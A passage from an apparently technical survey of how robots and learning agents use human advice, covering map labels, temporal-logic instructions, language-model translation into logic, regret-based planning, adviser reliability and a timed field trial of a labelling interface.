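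π(a|s) = π_L(a|s) · π_E(a|s) / Σ π_L(b|s) · π_E(b|s)

where π_L is the learner's policy, π_E is the advice, and the sum runs over all actions b. Suppose the learner would take the risky route with probability 0.8 and the detour with 0.2, while the adviser gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.08 and 0.18, so the agent takes the risky route 31% of the time. If the adviser gives every action the same value, the advice has no effect. A zero rules an action out completely, so a forbidden action is simply a zero in this formula.

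This method needs an adviser but no transition model. It guarantees safety only where the adviser assigns zeros, and only to the extent that the adviser is right. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) uses the probability that each action is safe as the advice. The resulting policy is never less safe than the original, but it can be almost as risky. If the risky route is 90.4% safe and the detour is 100% safe, the agent in the example still takes the risky route 78% of the time.

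In one test of the Actor-Advisor, a simulated robot had to reach a charging station on a table. A backup policy made it turn whenever it faced an edge and was too close, and another rule helped it line up with the charger. The agent learned better when its learning rule included this advice than when the advice only overrode its actions. In states where the advice dictates a single action, though, the agent's own policy doesn't change, so if the operator later withdraws the advice, the agent has learned nothing from its visits to those states about what to do there.

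In *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2018) compared an earlier version of their method with rewards and punishments from a simulated person. On a large grid with five rooms, 700 pieces of advice led to slightly better results than 10,000 punishments. The simulated person knew the best route, which real operators often don't know.

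Wrong advice does less damage if it is soft. Suppose the adviser gives the worse of two actions a probability of 99% and the better one 1%. An agent that learns a policy directly can still become certain of the better action. Its own probability for the worse action is then zero, and so is the product with the adviser's. An agent that keeps exploring can't reach that certainty, and if its own policy would choose the worse action only once in a thousand moves, the advice raises that to about 9% of the time.

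Wrong orders are harder to work around. In another example from Plisnier and colleagues, an agent can accept a reward of 1 or move to a second state, where one action earns 10 and the other loses 10. A mistaken adviser forces it to take the losing action there. Q-learning, a common algorithm, values each state as if the agent will take the best action next. It therefore still values the second state at 10, and the agent keeps going there and losing 10. An agent that learns from the rewards it actually receives avoids the second state and takes the reward of 1.

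## Advice about order and timing

An operator might tell a robot, "Do not enter the hall until you have the key", but none of the four labels can express this. A label on a cell stays the same for the whole mission, while the hall should be forbidden only until the robot picks up the key. The operator could mark the hall as forbidden and remove the mark later, but would have to watch for the right moment. As with the rule about mail that sits too long, the state doesn't include what the instruction depends on, here whether the robot has the key.

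### Always, eventually and until

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs, is a language for such instructions. A formula is true or false of a whole run, meaning the sequence of states the robot passes through. It combines simple facts about a state, such as "the robot is in the hall", using "and", "or", "not" and a few operators for time:

- "always p" means that p holds now and at every later step.
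- "eventually p" means that p holds now or at some later step.
- "p until q" means that q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before that.

The last definition is stricter than everyday English. "Not hall until key" is false if the robot never gets the key, even if it never enters the hall. Most operators would probably accept a run in which the robot needs neither, so their instruction calls for a weaker version, which adds "or always not hall". Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested students and researchers on LTL, and half of one class of 57 students confused the two versions when translating formulas into English. Both versions also allow the robot to enter the hall at the same step on which it gets the key, so a robot that enters to pick up a key just inside the door could satisfy them.

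Here are three instructions as formulas:

| Instruction | Formula | Hard or soft |
|---|---|---|
| Never drive into the acid | always (not acid) | Hard |
| Do not enter the hall until you have the key | (not hall until key) or always (not hall) | Hard |
| Pass the pressure gauge on the way, if you can | eventually gauge | Soft |

The logic does not express the last column. The formula has no term for "if you can", so the operator or the designer has to record separately what the planner may do when it cannot satisfy the formula. The shields described earlier treat their formulas as hard constraints. *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience*, the drone study, also encoded the advice of its 24 participants in this logic.

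### From a formula to a larger map

A planner for MDPs must be able to determine, in each state, whether the hall is allowed. An automaton, a small machine that moves between a few memory states during a run, can supply this information. The hall instruction needs two memory states, "no key" and "key". The automaton starts in "no key", moves to "key" when the robot reaches the key's cell, and stays there.

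The planner then pairs every cell with every memory state. If the map has 20 cells, the larger model has 40 states, such as (hall, no key) and (hall, key). Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*, define the transitions of this product model as follows, where m and m′ are memory states:

T((s, m), a, (s′, m′)) = T(s, a, s′) if the automaton moves from m to m′ when the robot arrives in s′, and 0 otherwise

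Rewards carry over unchanged. The result is like two stacked copies of the floor plan, with a one-way lift in the key's cell from the lower copy to the upper one. The instruction becomes an ordinary forbidden label on the lower copy of the hall, so the planner can apply any of the earlier methods to it, including penalties, rankings, limits on risk and bans on actions.

Suppose the goal is worth 20, each move costs 1 and no move fails. The robot can reach the goal in three ways:

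- straight through the hall without the key, in 4 moves, for a score of 16
- round the outside, in 11 moves, for a score of 9
- to the key and back (5 moves each way) and then through the hall, in 14 moves, for a score of 6

If the instruction is hard, the planner deletes every move into the hall on the lower copy, and the robot goes round the outside. With the stricter "until", the goal counts only on the upper copy, so the robot must fetch a key it doesn't need, which takes three more moves. If the instruction is soft, the planner could subtract a penalty the first time the robot breaks it. Preventing a second penalty requires a third memory state, "broken", which brings the total to 60 states. The robot then cuts through the hall whenever the penalty is below 7, so the penalty sets a hidden trade-off, as the weights in any weighted sum do.

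When moves can fail, the planner can look for the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. Fu and Topcu show that this is the same as maximising the probability of reaching a certain set of states in the product model. For an instruction that never ends, such as "keep returning to the charger", that set consists of regions where the robot can stay forever while obeying the instruction.

The main drawback is the number of states. Memory states multiply just as records of visited cells do, so ten independent instructions about ten different keys would turn the 20 cells into 20,480 states. A hard "always not acid" adds no states, since the planner only has to delete moves. A single complicated formula can add more states than ten simple ones, because the product needs a deterministic automaton, and in the worst case its number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

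Anything else the planner has to track multiplies the number of states again. Two levels of operator attention, for example, would turn the 40 states of the hall example into 80. Fu and Topcu include attention in their model because a robot can hand over control only when the operator is paying attention. In their example, a robot arm puts small objects in a box with a success rate of 85% on its own and 95% under remote control. For large objects, the rates are 50% and 75%. The planner balances the chance of satisfying the formula against the operator's effort.

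### Advice that guides exploration

A learning agent can treat a formula as a suggestion instead of a rule. In *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues gave formulas to an agent that had to learn what its actions did. They define advice as a recommendation that may be incomplete or wrong, so it should influence what the agent tries first without ruling anything out.

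Their agent moves around a grid with walls, nails, keys and locked doors. Each action costs 1, stepping on nails costs 10, and reaching the red door with a key earns 1,000. One piece of advice is to get the key and then go to the door:

eventually (at key and next (eventually at door))

where "next" refers to the following step. Another is "always not at a nail".

The agent must already be able to tell which facts in the formula are true in its current state, such as whether it is at the key, and roughly estimate how many actions it would take to make each fact true or false. For places, the researchers used the distance along rows and columns, ignoring walls. If the agent is three cells to the left of the key, it estimates that 2 more actions would remain after moving right, even if a wall is in the way. For "p and q" the agent takes the larger of the two estimates, and for "p or q" the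 smaller.

Each part of the advice has an automaton that tracks progress and indicates which fact would bring the agent closer to satisfying that part. The learning algorithm, R-MAX, assumes that untried actions earn the highest possible reward, so in practice the agent heads for the nearest one. With advice, the agent heads for the untried action with the best estimated progress, and avoids actions that seem likely to violate the advice as long as it has others to try. If the agent steps on a nail anyway, the automaton returns to its previous state and the advice to avoid nails still applies.

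The harder test used ten random maps, each with four rooms of 25 by 25 cells in a row. About a third of the cells were walls, nails or holes, and falling into a hole brought a penalty of 1,000 and ended the attempt. The researchers ran five trials per map for each piece of advice. Without advice, the agent never reached the last door in 50,000 training steps. Advice to fetch each key and then go to a door didn't help enough, because the agent always fell into a hole first. Advice to avoid nails and holes worked better, and combining the two worked best.

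On a single map of 25 by 50 cells, Toro Icarte and colleagues also gave the agent deliberately bad advice, to visit every nail. Over 20 trials, the typical agent first learned to follow this advice and then slowly moved to the best policy. The advice affects only the order in which the agent tries actions. The agent keeps exploring until it has tried every action it can reach, then computes its policy from the rewards and transitions it has observed, without using the advice. When every action has a fixed outcome, one try is enough to learn it, and the researchers prove that the agent finds the best policy given enough steps. On the same map, an agent given good advice, to get the key, did better early on than one without advice but took longer to reach the best policy.

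The proof doesn't cover moves that can fail. In a May 2018 talk, Toro Icarte and colleagues presented results for a grid where moves failed 20% of the time. They used a different algorithm, in which the advice helped set the agent's starting estimates. Early performance dropped as they cut the advice from "key, then door, avoiding nails" to "key, then door" and then to "key". The agent again recovered from the advice to visit every nail.

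Like the fading weight in PIES, this method limits the harm of bad advice but is unsuitable for warning an agent about an acid puddle, because the agent will eventually try driving into it.

### Preferences, reward machines and restraining bolts

Other systems use temporal instructions to change which behaviour counts as best. PDDL is a standard language for describing planning problems, and PDDL3, which Alfonso Gerevini and Derek Long designed for a planning competition in 2006, added constraints on the whole course of a plan. One of them, "sometime-before", can require that if the robot is ever in the hall, it had the key at some earlier step. This lets the robot skip both the key and the hall, but stops it from entering the hall to pick up a key just inside the door. Whoever writes the problem can make each constraint hard or turn it into a preference, which the plan may violate for a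 penalty set in the problem.

A reward machine, which Toro Icarte and three colleagues introduced in 2018, is an automaton that gives rewards as it changes state. For the hall, it could give a reward for reaching the goal only if the robot had not entered the hall too early. The learner can see the machine's structure, so it can use one experience to update its estimates for every state of the machine. From a single step through the hall, for example, it can learn about taking that step both with and without the key. A mistake in the machine changes the final policy, unlike a mistake in advice for exploration.

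Restraining bolts, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues proposed in 2019, are named after the devices that control droids in *Star Wars*. A bolt is a separate component that uses its own sensors to monitor formulas about the agent's behaviour and gives the agent extra reward for satisfying them. The agent doesn't need to sense what the formulas describe, only to receive the bolt's memory state and rewards. Unlike a shield, a bolt doesn't block actions, so an agent that can earn more reward by violating a formula may learn to do so.

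### From plain language to formulas

All these methods need someone to write the formula, and people often get it wrong. In the study by Greenman and colleagues, 47% of the formulas that students wrote from English sentences were wrong, as were 28% of those by researchers who had used LTL before. The most common mistake was leaving out an "always". Adding one can be just as serious a mistake. For example, "(always not hall) until key" bans the robot from the hall forever unless it starts with the key, even though the formula looks like a careful version of the instruction.

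Language models can write the formula instead, but their accuracy depends heavily on the test. In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) found that one existing system correctly translated 100% of their abstract sentences, such as "prop_1 until prop_2". But when systems also had to match ordinary phrases to the terms of a particular environment, such as "long chair" to the object listed as a bench, the best one got only 46% to 60% right.

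Newer models don't remove this gap. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 5,900 sentences generated from random formulas. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, translating 67.7% correctly without examples and 69.0% with a few. On instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions, it translated 48.4% correctly. Accuracy fell as formulas became more complex, and many of the random formulas were far more complicated than anything an operator would say. Some of the sentences were also at fault, since the researchers had to rewrite 29.3% of the paraphrases.

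Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, took 15 requirements from real software documents and had six models translate each one five times. The models got between 63% and 83% right on the first try. They correctly translated a simple "until" requirement in 97% of attempts, but managed only 17% for one that allowed a manual override except under two conditions. They tended to write that the override was allowed if neither condition held, which does not forbid it when one of them does. An operator who says "you may use the hall except during a fire drill" could therefore end up with a formula that permits using the hall during the drill.

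Automatic checks cannot catch such errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) presents a translator that rejects formulas that are contradictory or always true. Its outputs passed this check 86% of the time but matched the intended meaning only 28% of the time, so most of the formulas that passed were still wrong. The translator uses an older, smaller language model, so its low accuracy is weak evidence about current ones.

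A translator can also ask for help when it is unsure. In *ConformalNL2LTL*, Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025) build the formula one symbol at a time and ask the main model the same question repeatedly. If its answers vary too much, the system consults a second model, and if the choice is still unclear, the user picks from the remaining options. They report that the system can reach 99% accuracy on delivery tasks while asking the user only 0.378% of the time. The accuracy guarantee assumes that new instructions resemble those used for calibration and that the user picks the right symbol. The students' results make the second assumption doubtful for untrained operators.

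Bayat and colleagues instead translate the formula back into English by fixed rules and ask the user to confirm it. This should expose a missing exception, but not the problem with "until", because their rules turn the strict logical operator back into the English word "until". The user would read almost the same sentence they had typed and approve it, and the robot would fetch the unneeded key. An example run would probably work better, because a user who saw a run round the outside of the hall marked as a violation would know at once that the formula was wrong. English and colleagues supply one run that satisfies each formula and one that violates it, though they use them to test translators rather than to help users check formulas.

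## Using advice as evidence about what the operator wants

The methods described so far use a weight, a rank or a limit to fix in advance how much a label counts. A planner can instead treat this as unknown. It starts with a set of reward functions, any of which might describe what the operator wants, and uses each piece of advice to rule some of them out. While several remain, it needs a policy that does reasonably well under all of them.

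### Planning with several possible rewards

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) sets out the usual way to represent uncertainty about the reward function. An imprecise-reward MDP has the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP, but a set of possible reward functions instead of one. The set might contain every reward function that stays between a lower and an upper limit in each state.

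Suppose the designer of the robot in the three corridors is sure of most weights (20 for the goal, −1 per move, −10 for a forbidden cell and −1 for an undesired one) but thinks a desired cell could be worth either 0 or 5. This gives two possible reward functions. Under each function, a route's regret is the best route's value minus its own.

| Route | Value if desired cells are worth 0 | Value if they are worth 5 | Lowest value | Largest regret |
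|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| B | 11 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1 |

A cautious planner could choose the route with the highest lowest value, a rule known as maximin. It would take B, gaining one point in the worst case and giving up nine if desired cells are worth 5. Minimax regret chooses the policy with the smallest largest regret:

min over π of max over r of [V*(r) − V(π, r)]

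where V*(r) is the best value any policy can achieve under reward function r. This rule selects C, and guarantees that no other route would have been more than one point better. The planner could also average over the two reward functions, but it would need a probability for each. It would then take C unless it was more than 90% sure that desired cells were worth nothing. Unlike the regret in the Advice-MDP, which the algorithm divides by a range for each criterion, this regret is in units of reward.

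Choosing between routes at random can lower the largest regret further. A robot that takes B one time in ten and C otherwise has a largest regret of 0.9. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a robust planning example with one state and two actions, where the best policy chooses each action with equal probability. An operator might find it hard to supervise a robot that chooses at random.

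A minimax-regret policy is also harder to compute than an ordinary one. The planner can't work backwards from the goal, because the worst-case reward function has to be the same at every step. Regan and Boutilier's planner alternates between two calculations. The first finds the policy with the lowest maximum regret over a short list of reward functions. The second searches the whole set for the reward function that gives that policy the most regret, and adds it to the list. The planner stops when the search finds no reward function that gives the policy more regret than those already on the list.

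In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) study the case where the transition probabilities may be uncertain too. They prove that finding even a single best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They also consider preparing several policies and choosing one once the uncertainty is resolved. In their tests, adding a second policy reduced regret the most, often to near zero. If a robot has two likely readings of its operator's wishes, it may therefore be enough to prepare a plan for each and ask just before the mission which reading is right.

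### Asking only what affects the plan

Now suppose a desired cell can be worth any amount y from 0 to 5. Route C scores 10 + 2y, so it beats B whenever y is above 0.5. If the operator tells the robot to take C, the planner can rule out every value below 0.5. y could still be 1 or 4, but C is the best route either way, so the planner needs no more advice to choose a route.

Regan and Boutilier tested this idea with questions of the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the range still possible. One way to choose the next question is to pick the reward with the widest range. Another, which they call "current solution", also considers how often the current policy, or the rival policy that gives it the most regret, takes each action in each state, because a reward that neither policy would collect can't change the regret.

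On 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each, the planner using the second method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. By then, the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width, compared with 15.6% when the planner always asked about the widest range. In a simulated problem of allocating computing resources, with 900 state-action pairs, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the pairs. A program answered the questions, and a person would probably find some of them hard. Regan and Boutilier suggest rephrasing them as choices between a certain outcome and a gamble.

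A planner may later need information it didn't ask for. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a planner can have small regret over one set of policies without having learned the person's preferences accurately. If crates add four moves to C, C scores 6 + 2y. B is better by 4 points if y is 0.5, but C is better by 5 if y is 5, so the planner has to ask again.

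### Saying what to do, and why

Operators may find it easier to say what they would do than to answer questions about rewards. *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Benavent and Zanuttini, 2018) compares several types of such advice. In their model, a piece of advice is a condition that the true reward function must meet. The user need not know the function's numerical values.

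- With action advice, the user watches the agent's plan and names an action at least as good as the one it chose. The user has to see the plan but doesn't need to know the best action.
- With optimal action advice, the user names the best action in a state. This rules out more reward functions and doesn't depend on the agent's plan, but the user must know what is best.
- With gain-risk successor advice, the user also names the outcome they hope for.

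Their example of the last type is a driver going from city A to city B, who can take road X or road Y and easily switch between them. The GPS picks X because it is shorter, but the driver prefers Y for its view of a canyon, although rain may hide it. If the driver only says "from A take Y", the GPS starts on Y and switches to X as soon as it can. This satisfies the advice, because the driver might have preferred only the first stretch of Y. If the driver adds that the aim is to see the canyon, the GPS stays on Y until the canyon and then switches.

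The GPS can also calculate a minimum value for the view. If Y scores 6 points worse than X, the canyon is visible 60% of the time and the view is the driver's only reason for preferring Y, the view must be worth at least 10 points. Marking the canyon as desired would have shown where the driver wanted to go, but not that the view was worth the detour.

An action can have several possible outcomes, so the model needs a rule for which one the user would name. Benavent and Zanuttini assume it is the outcome s′ with the highest value of

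T(s, a, s′) · V(s′) + (1 − T(s, a, s′)) · V_min

where V(s′) is the value of that outcome to the user and V_min is the value of the worst state. In other words, the user names the outcome whose probability times its advantage over the worst state is largest. Take a lottery ticket that costs 1 and has a 1% chance of winning 101. The most likely outcome is losing, but the user who buys it is hoping to win, and the formula selects winning. Without the V_min term, adding the same amount to every reward could switch the named outcome to losing, even though it would not change the best decision.

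The formal definition covers only the outcomes of a single action. On a detailed road map, the first move along Y leads only to the next stretch of Y, so the driver could not name the canyon. The example works only if the model treats the drive to the canyon as one action.

### What the simulations found

In the experiments, a program played the user. It had access to the true reward function and always gave correct advice. In the one-shot version, the agent showed its plan once and received all the advice together. In the step-by-step version, the user gave one piece of advice and the agent showed a revised plan, up to ten times. Regan and Boutilier's two methods determined which state each piece of advice was about. Benavent and Zanuttini then measured how much worse the agent's policy was than the best one under the true reward function.

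They first ran 50 simulations on random MDPs with 20 to 50 states and two to four actions per state. The agent knew only that the reward in two-thirds of the states lay between −1,000 and 1,000. Fewer than ten pieces of advice given one at a time led to better policies than an average of 17 pieces of optimal action advice given at once. When the agent revises its plan after each piece, the next piece can address a mistake the agent is still making. Naming the hoped-for outcome helped considerably when the advice was given all at once but made almost no difference when it was given one piece at a time.

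On the same problems, Benavent and Zanuttini also measured the agent's largest regret over the rewards it still considered possible. Questions about reward limits reduced this regret quickly, but advice did worse than no advice. This is surprising because ruling out reward functions can't increase the minimax regret if the starting conditions stay the same. Whatever the cause, an agent that used this measure to decide when to stop asking could keep asking for advice long after its plan had become good.

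The second set of problems used grids of between 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 cells. The agent could move in eight directions or stay still, with a small chance of ending up in a neighbouring cell. Over ten runs, step-by-step advice had an even larger advantage, partly because the agent's first plan was already good and the user made only eight comments on it on average. Naming the outcome added nothing, since the outcome was almost always the next cell in the direction of travel. An operator advising a robot on single moves on a map would probably see the same result.

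The third set was designed to make the choice of direction matter. The states formed a diamond, with a row of unknown rewards across the middle that every shortest route had to cross. One action led to the lower left or lower right with equal probability. Recommending that action doesn't indicate which side is better unless the user also names the side they hope for. One-shot advice with outcomes did very well here, and step-by-step advice did badly. Benavent and Zanuttini attribute the poor result to the two selection methods, which had trouble finding useful advice away from the agent's current route. This is a weakness of the selection methods more than of step-by-step advice, since a person looking at the whole map could have pointed to the other side.

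The method requires correct advice. If an operator mistakenly tells the robot to take corridor B, the planner rules out every value of y above 0.5. It can't restore those values later, even if the operator repeatedly says to take C.

### Preferences added to demonstrations

People can also show an agent what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to find a reward function under which a person's demonstrated behaviour would be the best choice. Many reward functions usually fit, including one that is zero everywhere, and demonstrators make mistakes. Kunapuli, Odom and colleagues (2013), in *Guiding Autonomous Agents to Better Behaviors through Human Advice*, add advice to narrow the choice. An expert sorts some states or actions into a preferred set and an avoided set, and the learned reward must satisfy

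score(preferred) − score(avoided) ≥ ζ + δ

for every pair. The expert can raise δ (delta) to demand a minimum gap or make it negative to allow some violation. The program chooses ζ (zeta), which can't be negative, and tries to make it as large as possible while also fitting the demonstrations.

The score can be the long-term value of an action, the long-term value of a state, or a state's immediate reward. The last two can differ. A muddy cell one move from the goal has a high long-term value, but its immediate reward may be low. An operator who marks a cell as desired could mean that the cell itself is good or that it leads somewhere good, and the Caen labels don't distinguish these.

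Kunapuli and colleagues found that advice improved performance in all four simulated tasks they tested: crossing a grid with pits, sailing across a lake, controlling traffic lights and driving on a motorway. On the grid, agents that learned only from demonstrations never reached the goal more than half the time, while those with advice about states did nearly as well as possible after a few demonstrations. Preferences about states worked better than preferences about actions in every task except driving. They also took less work to write, requiring two or three pieces of advice compared with 8 to 45 for preferences about actions, although each piece could cover many states.

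Advice was particularly useful for places the demonstrator never went. When an operator always steers around a pit or a puddle of acid, the demonstrations contain no information about how bad it is, whereas a label provides that information directly.

The researchers also left out or changed 10% of the states in the advice. Good demonstrations let the agent make up for some of the missing advice, but incorrect advice did more harm. The formula suggests that this is because the learned reward, with δ at zero as in all four tasks, can score a preferred state equal to an avoided one but never below it. The program may therefore override the demonstrations, which can't reverse the advice however much evidence they contain.

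### A stated reward as a clue

An agent can also treat a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who builds a robot for places with grass and dirt paths. Her reward function rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot is then used somewhere with lava, which the function doesn't cover, and it may drive straight in.

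Their remedy is to consider where the designer expected the robot to work. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour in that setting:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

Here V is how well the robot would score on the true reward if it followed the stated reward on the designer's own map. The number β (beta) represents how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

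If the designer's map has no lava, a true reward with a penalty of 100 for lava and one with no penalty give the same V. The stated reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the relative probability of the two true rewards stays the same. V does change with the penalty for grass, so the robot learns something about how much the designer wants to avoid grass.

The robot also has to account for this uncertainty when it plans. If it maximised the average reward, it would behave as though the average penalty were certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it plan for the worst reward among a sample of likely ones. In simulation, this robot avoided lava reliably when its sensors had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, and it also did well with raw sensor readings. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into grass, dirt or target. In that case, the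 robot had to infer both which reward on the raw readings would explain behaviour planned on the sorted cells and how uncertain that reward was.

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also misses good surprises, such as a pot of gold. Planning for the worst case also depends on what counts as zero. If the designer measures all rewards relative to one action, that action always scores zero, and the robot chooses it unless another is better under every likely reward. Minimax regret doesn't have this problem because it compares policies under the same reward function, so any amount added to all their scores cancels out.

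The same reasoning could help a robot interpret unlabeled cells. If the puddle was visible on the map when the operator added labels, and the robot's displayed route went through it, the missing label is some evidence that the puddle is harmless. It isn't evidence if the puddle appeared later. To tell these cases apart, a planner would need to store when the operator last looked at each part of the map, which the Caen models don't do.

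Later methods collect more evidence from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each environment, and the robot combines them, treating each as independent evidence about a single true reward function. The system in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) proposes new environments for the designer to consider, which can reveal gaps like the lava before the robot is in use.

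### When the adviser may be wrong

Advice can also be evidence about the world. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, study an agent that can't fully observe its surroundings and receives suggestions from someone with different information. The agent doesn't know how reliable these suggestions are. The model assumes that the chance of suggesting action σ (sigma) in state s is

P(σ | s, λ) ∝ exp(λ · Q(s, σ))

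where Q is the value of the action and λ (lambda) is the adviser's reliability. For three actions worth 5, 4 and 3, an adviser with λ = 0 suggests each equally often. With λ = 1, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and with λ = 5 the adviser almost always suggests the best action. *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* (2022) had already treated suggestions as observations, but assumed a fixed reliability. The newer agent estimates the state and the reliability together.

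In a simplified example, a robot assigns a 30% probability to a puddle being acid and 60% to its adviser being reliable. A reliable adviser recommends a detour 95% of the time if the puddle is acid and 5% of the time if it is water, while an unreliable one recommends it half the time regardless. If the adviser recommends the detour, the probability of acid rises to 59%, and the probability that the adviser is reliable falls to 49% because the advice was unexpected. The probability that the adviser is reliable then rises to 74% if a sensor confirms acid, or drops to 13% if the sensor finds water.

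This calculation requires the robot and the adviser to want the same thing, and the robot to know what that is. Otherwise, a detour around clean water might only mean that the operator wants to keep the robot dry. Benavent and Zanuttini make the opposite assumption, that the agent knows how the world works but not what the user wants. A label on a map could be evidence about the world or about what the user wants.

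Asmar and Kochenderfer tested their agent in Tag, a simulated chase on a grid. An agent without suggestions scored −10.7. With a poor adviser (λ = 1), an agent that always followed suggestions scored −13.7, while one that estimated the adviser's reliability scored −8.0, as well as an agent given the correct λ from the start. With a good adviser (λ = 5), the estimating agent scored −2.8. A version that allowed for a 5% chance of reliability changing at each step adjusted faster when an adviser got worse. But its estimates drifted back towards uncertainty within about one chase, so it lost some of what it had learned about a steady adviser.

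Advisers can also state how sure they are. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025) describes a method in which a person rates grid cells from −2 to +2 and the system combines each rating with a measure of uncertainty. Belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u add up to 1, and the probability that a cell is beneficial is b + a·u, where a is the probability without any advice. If a is 0.5, a disbelief of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.4 give a probability of 20%. Complete disbelief gives a probability of zero, which amounts to a ban. Dagenais and David report that even uncertain advice substantially improved learning, and argue that an early but uncertain warning can be worth more than a certain one that comes too late.

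Advice can also go wrong by being too general. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" made an agent much worse at a simple version of the game Kangaroo, which it could learn almost perfectly without help. Advice improved learning in a block-stacking task, where the agent asked for it in situations it found uncertain.

Deciding when to ask is difficult if the agent doesn't know whether the adviser is any good. In Tag, where asking used up a move, Asmar and Kochenderfer's agent learned to ignore an adviser who gave random suggestions, and asked only 0.33 times per chase on average. In a second task, collecting rock samples, the agent also lost a point for each question, and it never asked, even when the adviser was excellent. An agent that trusted the same adviser from the start scored 11.8, compared with 10.2 for one without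 suggestions. Asmar and Kochenderfer consider it rational not to ask when the expected benefit is too small, but an agent that never asks can't find out that its adviser is good.

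## Interfaces for giving advice and the operator time they take

Before a planner can use a label, someone has to notice the hazard, find it on the map and mark it. The most direct evidence on how long labelling takes comes from a trial by Vanhée and colleagues, who built a complete robot system around the Advice-MDP and timed people using it. The results favour labels, but partly because of how the researchers set up the alternatives.

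### From laser map to waypoints

The robots were NERVAs, which can drive at up to 15 km/h and are tough enough for a person to throw them over an obstacle. The team's industrial partners already used them, but only by remote control. With the new system, a mission runs as follows:

1. The robot scans its surroundings with a laser and builds a map.
2. The map appears on a tablet on the operator's wrist, next to video from the robot.
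3. The operator taps a type of advice and draws points, lines or shapes on the map: green for desired areas, orange for undesired and red for forbidden. The operator also marks the goals.
4. The program reduces the map from 4,096 by 4,096 pixels to 400 by 400 hexagonal tiles and computes a policy with the Advice-MDP algorithm.
5. It converts the policy into a route with as few waypoints as possible, because a robot that followed the tiles one by one would keep stopping to turn.
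6. The tablet displays the route, and the operator decides whether the robot should follow it. A "rush mode" skips this step.

The operator can change the labels while the robot is driving. The program updates the route when the labels change or when the laser detects a new obstacle in the way. Replanning within two seconds may still be too slow for a robot under threat, so Vanhée and colleagues suggest adding reflexes such as dodging to make the robot harder to hit while it replans.

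Each pixel covers 4 square centimetres, so the map is about 82 metres across and a tile about 20 centimetres wide. A tile counts as blocked if it contains even one obstacle pixel. This keeps the robot away from walls but could make a narrow gap count as blocked.

### The corridor and the hole

The trial had two missions. In the corridor mission, the robot had to reach the other side of a building and needed no advice. In the hole mission, it had to avoid a virtual hole in the floor that was missing from the planner's model. The trial compared the Advice-MDP with teleoperation, an ordinary planner without advice, plan revision (where the operator rejects routes until one is acceptable) and action pruning (where the operator checks the robot's actions during training).

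| Mission | System | Mission time | Operator time | "Effectiveness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Advice-MDP | 33.7 s | 0 s | 100% |
| Corridor | Teleoperation | 22.3 s | 22.3 s | 0% |
| Corridor | Planner without advice | 34.5 s | 0 s | 100% |
| Corridor | Plan revision | 35.0 s | 1.7 s | 95.1% |
| Corridor | Action pruning | 269.9 s | 348.8 s | – |
| Hole | Advice-MDP | 43.4 s | 8.1 s | 81.3% |
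| Hole | Teleoperation | 27.2 s | 27.2 s | 0% |
| Hole | Planner without advice | Falls in | 0 s | 100% |
| Hole | Plan revision | 75.2 s | 34.9 s | 54.6% |
| Hole | Action pruning | 316.7 s | 472.7 s | – |

In the hole mission, labels saved the operator 19.1 seconds compared with driving the robot, but the mission took 16.2 seconds longer because a human driver can go faster and doesn't stop to turn at waypoints. Labels are therefore worthwhile if the operator has something else to do, and less so if the robot has to arrive quickly.

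Vanhée and colleagues define effectiveness as the percentage of the mission that the robot completes autonomously. Their 81.3% matches the share of mission time without the operator, (43.4 − 8.1)/43.4, so it gives no information beyond the two times. The score also rises if the robot is slower. With the same 8.1 seconds of advice, a mission of 80 seconds would have scored 90%. The planner without advice scores 100% even though the robot falls into the hole. For plan revision, the same calculation gives 95.1% in the corridor, as in the table, but 53.6% in the hole, so the published 54.6% is probably a misprint.

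The Advice-MDP's operator time of zero in the corridor suggests that the approval step was turned off or that the researchers didn't count it. Plan revision took 1.7 seconds there because the operator had to check a route that was already fine, and approving a route from the Advice-MDP would presumably take about as long. The comparison therefore leaves out the short time the operator needs for approval, which is the last chance to stop a route through a red area.

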